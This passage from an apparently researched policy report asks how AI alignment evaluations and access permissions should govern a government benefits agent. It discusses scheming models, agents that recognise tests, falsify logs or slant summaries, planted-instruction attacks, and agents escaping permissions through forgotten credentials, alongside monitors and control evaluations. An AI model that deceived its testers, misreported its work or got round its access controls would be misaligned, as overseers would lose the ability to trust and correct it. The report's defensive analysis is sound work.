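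Giving evaluators more access doesn't always give the public more information. In November 2026, METR published two further assessments of Anthropic after seeing extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. METR may disclose when a company has used its right to redact and whether the missing material affected METR's findings.

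The US government may learn more about models than it publishes. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The benefits agency therefore can't tell from public documents whether federal testers looked for misalignment in the model it wants to buy, or how it could ask for the results. A state or foreign agency would probably have even more trouble finding out.

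A public system card describes a particular model, usually with the developer's own tools and instructions, while the agency will use different ones. The developer can also change the card after publishing it. An official who saved Astra's card on the day it came out would not have OpenAI's later warnings about what its alignment tests could establish.

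## Whether alignment evaluations can inform access decisions

An access decision concerns a particular user, record, action and set of circumstances. For example, the gateway decides whether the benefits agent, working for a named caseworker at 10.15 on a Tuesday, may read the payslip in one open case. An alignment evaluation produces a much more general result, such as the share of test scenarios in which one version of a model broke a rule. A share of 2%, for instance, doesn't identify which of the agent's requests the gateway should refuse.

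An official could still use an alignment evaluation for a broader decision, such as whether to use the model at all or how much access to give the agent. Its usefulness for that decision depends on how well the test results carry over to the agency.

### What a model's score leaves out

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats the behaviour of an AI system in use as a function of the model, the software around it (including its instructions and tools), and the setting (including the users, the task and the oversight). Testing the model alone can't establish how the system will behave in use unless the software and setting are fixed or make no difference.

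In a medical example, one system passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. Another makes the same model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system behaves more cautiously, but a test of the model alone would give both the same score.

For the benefits agent, a developer's evaluation would leave out at least five things:

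- The agency's instructions. Telling the agent to finish every report the same day might encourage shortcuts.
- Its tools. An old case system may return confusing errors that no test environment reproduced.
- Its data. Real files contain contradictions and people with the same name.
- Its attackers. Claimants can share the wording of a letter that worked.
- Later updates. A result for one model version may not hold for the next.

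Some of these gaps have measurable effects. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three models in four setups. People then scored 180 transcripts without knowing which setup had produced each one. The setup that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. If the benefits agency told its agent to show the evidence behind each draft, the instruction might therefore stop working if the agency changed models.

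The same researchers examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model's output helps the user verify it. A caseworker approving drafts needs that help. Many of the 16 are general chatbot tests rather than the staged scenarios described earlier, so the finding is a good reason to distrust general scores but a weaker reason to dismiss every alignment evaluation.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares safety scores for models on their own with scores for the same models inside agent software. Changing the question format raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others, and the choice of scoring rule could create or reverse a finding. However, two models in the same software differed by 35.6 percentage points on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The choice of model therefore matters, even if a published score is a poor estimate of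 how the finished agent will behave.

### Treating every model as untrusted

One response is to set the agent's permissions as if the model might do anything it is capable of. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no evaluation before launch can detect an agent that behaves correctly in tests and goes wrong only in use, and that monitoring the agent at work should therefore be the main safeguard.

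This argument is true by definition, so it doesn't establish how common such agents are. Tests do catch some bad behaviour, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its work on Mythos 5.

The practical argument is stronger. An engineer can show in an afternoon that the gateway refuses requests for a stranger's file, whichever model sends them, but nobody can show that a model has good intentions that way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that evaluations of agents may be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture real conditions only partly. They tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

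*RATION* (2026) extends this approach by limiting the total risk an agent can build up during a task. It infers normal tool use from past runs of similar tasks and adds limits taken from the user's request. A monitor with fixed rules then checks every tool call and keeps a running total. In one example, a planted instruction makes the agent try to send an email. The monitor blocks the email because the recipient is outside an explicit limit, and later steps in when the agent has taken too many actions that write data or run commands.

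An agent handling a report of a new job might normally make four reads and write one draft. The task would then stop at a 12th read, even if the agent had permission for each read separately. But an unusual, honest case with 30 documents would stop too.

Permissions also do little to prevent harm that an agent can cause while staying within them, such as writing a misleading summary. And the agency has to choose some model, so if it ignored all alignment evidence, it would be choosing on price and accuracy alone.

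### Requiring a pass before granting access

Alignment evaluations could be used like the vetting for a security clearance. Vetting determines whether a person is eligible to see classified material, and a separate judgement about their "need to know" determines which documents they see. An evaluation could likewise determine whether an agent is eligible for access, while permissions would still determine which files it can open.

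The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a response to the paper on agent identity by Booth and colleagues, proposes that an independent auditor test an agent's behaviour and issue a digital credential. The server that grants permissions would check for this credential before giving the agent access to anything sensitive. The credential would expire after a set period, and the certifying body could revoke it after an incident. A new model version, set of instructions or tool could require another assessment.

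The argument for certification is that existing identity standards confirm who an agent is and what it may access, but not how it behaves. Monitoring may come too late, because an agent can finish a task before anyone reads an alert.

The proposal describes the credential much more clearly than the test. The Box Commons, a trade association still being formed, is developing such credentials and so has an interest in agencies requiring them. Its assessment method is still at the planning stage, and the comment gives no evidence that a certified agent would cause less harm. NIST's post on the responses to the identity paper doesn't discuss behavioural certification.

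The riskiest part of the proposal is that agents with a higher certificate would need human approval less often. If the certificate were wrong, the agency would have weakened human oversight as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more cautious, and would let certificates support standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, while permissions in areas such as healthcare would change with the risk. Under that approach, a certificate might let an agent update a list of office opening hours, but would not be enough to let it open medical files.

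Someone also has to decide who issues the certificates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors with secure access to companies' private information, so that developers don't assess their own systems. Government testing is another option, but it has the secrecy problem described earlier. In addition, the review reported in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) is about cyber security, so a pass would be little evidence that an agent keeps honest records.

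### Testing the complete agent where it will work

The remaining option is for the agency to test its own agent on its own kinds of case, with its own instructions and tools. Vishwarupe and colleagues favour this because a claim about a system in use needs evidence from that system.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) sets out a procedure for the US military and intelligence agencies. Testers would begin in a controlled environment and look for behaviour such as lying, sabotage and secret attempts to gain more access. They would then repeat the tests in realistic conditions, starting with low stakes and unclassified information and gradually raising the stakes. If a monitor flagged something suspicious, testers could save everything the model had seen up to that point and run thousands of simulations of what it might have done next.

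The agency would define acceptable failure rates before testing, so that nobody could lower the standard after seeing the results. Pistillo and Stix don't think the science can yet support a precise threshold, so they suggest a range that depends on how sensitive the work is. They also distinguish between a model that misbehaves after testers give it a bad goal and one that misbehaves unprompted, which is much more worrying.

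The benefits agency could run one such test on 3,000 different reports that the agent can't finish because the tax check is out of service, and require that the agent never record a check that didn't run. By the earlier rule for clean trials, no failures in 3,000 would put the failure rate below about 0.1%. If the tax check were down for 1% of the year's 400,000 reports, the agency could expect no more than about four false entries. This estimate assumes that the test reports resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

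Local tests need skilled staff, and some need access that only the developer has. Developers could help by supplying a safety case for the model, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They concluded that customers would benefit from including the developer's safety case in their own, but that developers don't currently provide one.

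Even a good safety case can mislead a customer who reads only its main claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, which means a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend and hiding this from them. The main claim was that the "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers found that the argument supported a narrower claim, that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming when the company used it internally in a particular way. A benefits agency would need a separate argument for its own use of the model.

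Barrett and colleagues also propose testing whether decision-makers understand the case for safety. An authorising official might have to predict what would happen if the tax check failed, or explain which evidence would change her mind. The researchers designed such tests but haven't tried them on real decision-makers. The idea is still useful, because an official who can't answer those questions is relying on the person who wrote the safety case.

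An agency can combine all these approaches by setting permissions on the assumption that the model may misbehave, rejecting a model with bad published results, and running its own tests before widening access. It is harder to decide whether a good evaluation result justifies loosening a permission.

### How far the clearance comparison holds

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat AI models as potential insider threats, because the models have authorised access and the ability to misuse it. The memo recommends adapting existing US insider-threat programmes, which mostly cover people, by testing models in their intended use, monitoring them continuously and defining in advance which behaviour would end their access.

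Its claim that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. The memo itself acknowledges that misbehaviour in an artificial test doesn't mean a model will behave that way at work. Most of its authors also belong to Apollo Research, which runs tests of this kind. But the comparison is useful for identifying what a model would need in place of each part of a person's vetting:

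| Vetting of a person | Closest substitute for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past conduct, judged against common guidelines | Test results and recorded incidents | A new version has little history |
| Fear of prosecution or losing a career | The agency can withdraw access | This limits the damage but may not deter the model |
| Continuing background checks | New tests after every change | The model may recognise the tests |
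| Monitoring on classified networks | Logs and alarms for every request | An agent may act before anyone responds |
| Approval by a second person | Approval by a second model | Both models may make the same mistake |

The last row is a particular problem for agencies that want to save staff time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that splitting an action and its review between separate agents is less secure than splitting them between separate people. If both agents run on the same model, a letter that fools one will probably fool the other.

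Models are easier to vet than people in one way, because testers can put thousands of copies of a model in the same tempting situation. But a flaw the testers miss will be in every copy, including those at other agencies.

Vetting people is far from perfect. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats background checks, past violations and deterrents as evidence about employees' motives, but says that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk employees pose. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official with authorised access to counterintelligence files, hid his misconduct for decades.

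The larger difference is that a pass means only that the tests found no warning signs. Pistillo and Stix call their tests a "background check", but say they know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model will behave as intended.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 100 candidate models would falsify log entries in real use, and that a test catches five of them and never rejects a good model. Five of the 95 models that pass are bad, so a pass lowers the chance of choosing a bad model from 10% to about 5%. If the test caught only two because most of the bad models recognised it, the chance would still be about 8%.

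Failing an alignment evaluation is much stronger evidence about a model than passing one. The agency should be willing to reject a model because of a serious failure that the developer can't explain, but shouldn't grant a model wider access just because it passed.

### A simple model of the harm

A rough calculation helps to show what evaluations and permissions each contribute:

expected harm = chance of a harmful act × records reachable × harm per record

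Alignment evaluations provide evidence about the chance of a harmful act. Permissions determine how many records the agent can reach.

Suppose the benefits agent has a 2% chance each year of disclosing every record within its reach, and each disclosure does $100 of harm. Another model has a tenth of that chance. Both figures are invented. With a general search permission, the agent can reach 4 million records. With the daily limit described earlier, it can reach 1,600 before staff stop it, assuming they notice within a day. The expected harm per year would be:

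| Records reachable | 2% chance | 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | $8 million | $800,000 |
| 1,600 | $3,200 | $320 |

Narrowing the permissions cuts the expected harm by a factor of 2,500, compared with a factor of ten for switching to the safer model. Once the permissions are narrow, switching to the safer model saves only another $2,880 a year.

The agency can also verify the permissions much more easily than an equally effective improvement to the model. Such an improvement would have to cut the yearly chance of a harmful act from 2% to 0.0008%, and testers would need about 375,000 simulated years without one to show that with 95% confidence.

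The calculation gives all records equal weight, but disclosing the address of someone hiding from a violent partner could do more harm than disclosing thousands of payslips. Permissions help with this too, because the agency can withhold the most dangerous fields from the agent.

An agent can also cause harm without disclosing any records. Suppose it plays down awkward evidence in one of every 1,000 summaries, or 400 a year. Narrower permissions won't reduce that number, because each summary affects only one claimant and the agent needs her file to write it. The agency needs a model that does this less often, or caseworkers who read the evidence themselves. Alignment tests are most useful for this kind of harm, even if the permissions work perfectly.

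### When the agent can get past its permissions

A more serious flaw in the calculation is that it treats the number of reachable records as fixed. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a weakness or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. The agent in the Medicare portal case, for example, had no permission to enter the server. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators inside AI companies check whether agents can obtain credentials or data beyond what their tasks require. An agency could run the same check on its own network.

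Let q be the share of harmful acts in which the agent gets past its permissions and reaches all 4 million records. On average, a harmful act then reaches:

(1 − q) × 1,600 + q × 4,000,000 records

With the 2% model and $100 of harm per record, the results are:

| Harmful acts that get past the permissions | Average records reached | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | $3,200 |
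| 1 in 2,500 | about 3,200 | about $6,400 |
| 1 in 100 | about 41,600 | about $83,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 401,000 | about $803,000 |

If more than about one in 2,500 harmful acts gets past the permissions, the acts that get past account for most of the expected harm. If one in ten gets past, the permissions reduce the harm only about tenfold, the same reduction as switching to the safer model achieved.

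The share q is the chance that the agent tries to get past its permissions multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Alignment evaluations provide evidence about whether it will try. Whether it succeeds depends on its capabilities and the agency's security. The agency can test this by having skilled attackers try to break its controls. Pistillo and Stix call these tests control evaluations. They say the attackers must be at least as good at breaking the controls as the model could be, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve.

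Alignment evidence is essential when the agency can't show that an agent's attempt to bypass its controls would almost certainly fail, and a successful attempt would expose data whose loss would be unacceptable. For example, one version of the benefits agent can call only a few fixed functions through a gateway on a separate machine, with no other network connection. A control evaluation can examine almost everything this version could do, so the agency depends much less on its good behaviour. Another version writes and runs its own code on a network with old accounts and unpatched systems. A red team could find ten weaknesses there and still miss others, so the agency would depend heavily on the agent not looking for them.

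Evidence from alignment evaluations is probably weakest when the agency needs it most, because a model that can find a way through the agency's security may also be better at recognising a test.

The agency should first make a break-out less likely to succeed and less damaging. It can remove forgotten credentials, fix old systems and move the main database to a network the agent can't reach. If the agency can't do this, a good alignment score is not enough reason to grant access.

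### What evidence each kind of access could require

The table combines official advice with the proposals discussed above. No government has adopted it as a standard. "Joint guidance" means the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors.

| Access | Evidence about the limits | Evidence about the agent | Official backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one record | The gateway refuses every other file, even when a hostile script replaces the agent | It resists planted instructions, and the model has no serious unexplained failures in published alignment tests | Joint guidance backs least privilege and adversarial testing, but sets no alignment standard |
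| Search across records | Limits on the number and type of results, with alarms that staff have tested | When it can't finish a task, it stops and doesn't look up unrelated people | Joint guidance opposes broad access to sensitive data and names no test that would justify it |
| Combine tax and benefits data | Legal authority, and software that returns only the answer needed | It reports missing or conflicting data honestly | US law requires the authority, and normally independent verification before a cut based on a match; the honesty test is a proposal |
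| Draft a change | The agent can't change the payment itself | Low error rates on live cases, and caseworkers who catch planted errors | Joint guidance backs human approval and gradual release; the test of caseworkers is a proposal |
| Change records automatically | Caps, a delay before changes take effect, and rehearsed shutdown and repair | The agency's own alignment tests on the exact version, with failure limits set in advance, and a control evaluation by skilled attackers | Joint guidance backs reversibility and testing whether agents can bypass safeguards, but wants human approval for high-impact actions; the preset alignment limits are a proposal |

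Official backing for one entry is not approval of the access. Read strictly, the joint guidance would advise against every row when the records are claimants' files.

An agent needs evidence only for the things it is allowed to do. If it drafts changes in one open case, it needs the evidence for reading a record and for drafting, but not for searching. If it also uses the tax check, it needs the evidence for combining data. Automatic changes need the most evidence about the agent because no caseworker can catch a mistake before it affects the payment. Even so, changing a phone number should require less evidence than reducing someone's income.

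The agency should record which model version, instructions and tools produced each result. If the model were updated but the gateway hadn't changed, the agency could keep the results from the hostile script, because the script didn't use the model. But if the new version were much better at hacking, the agency would need to repeat the control evaluation with stronger attackers.
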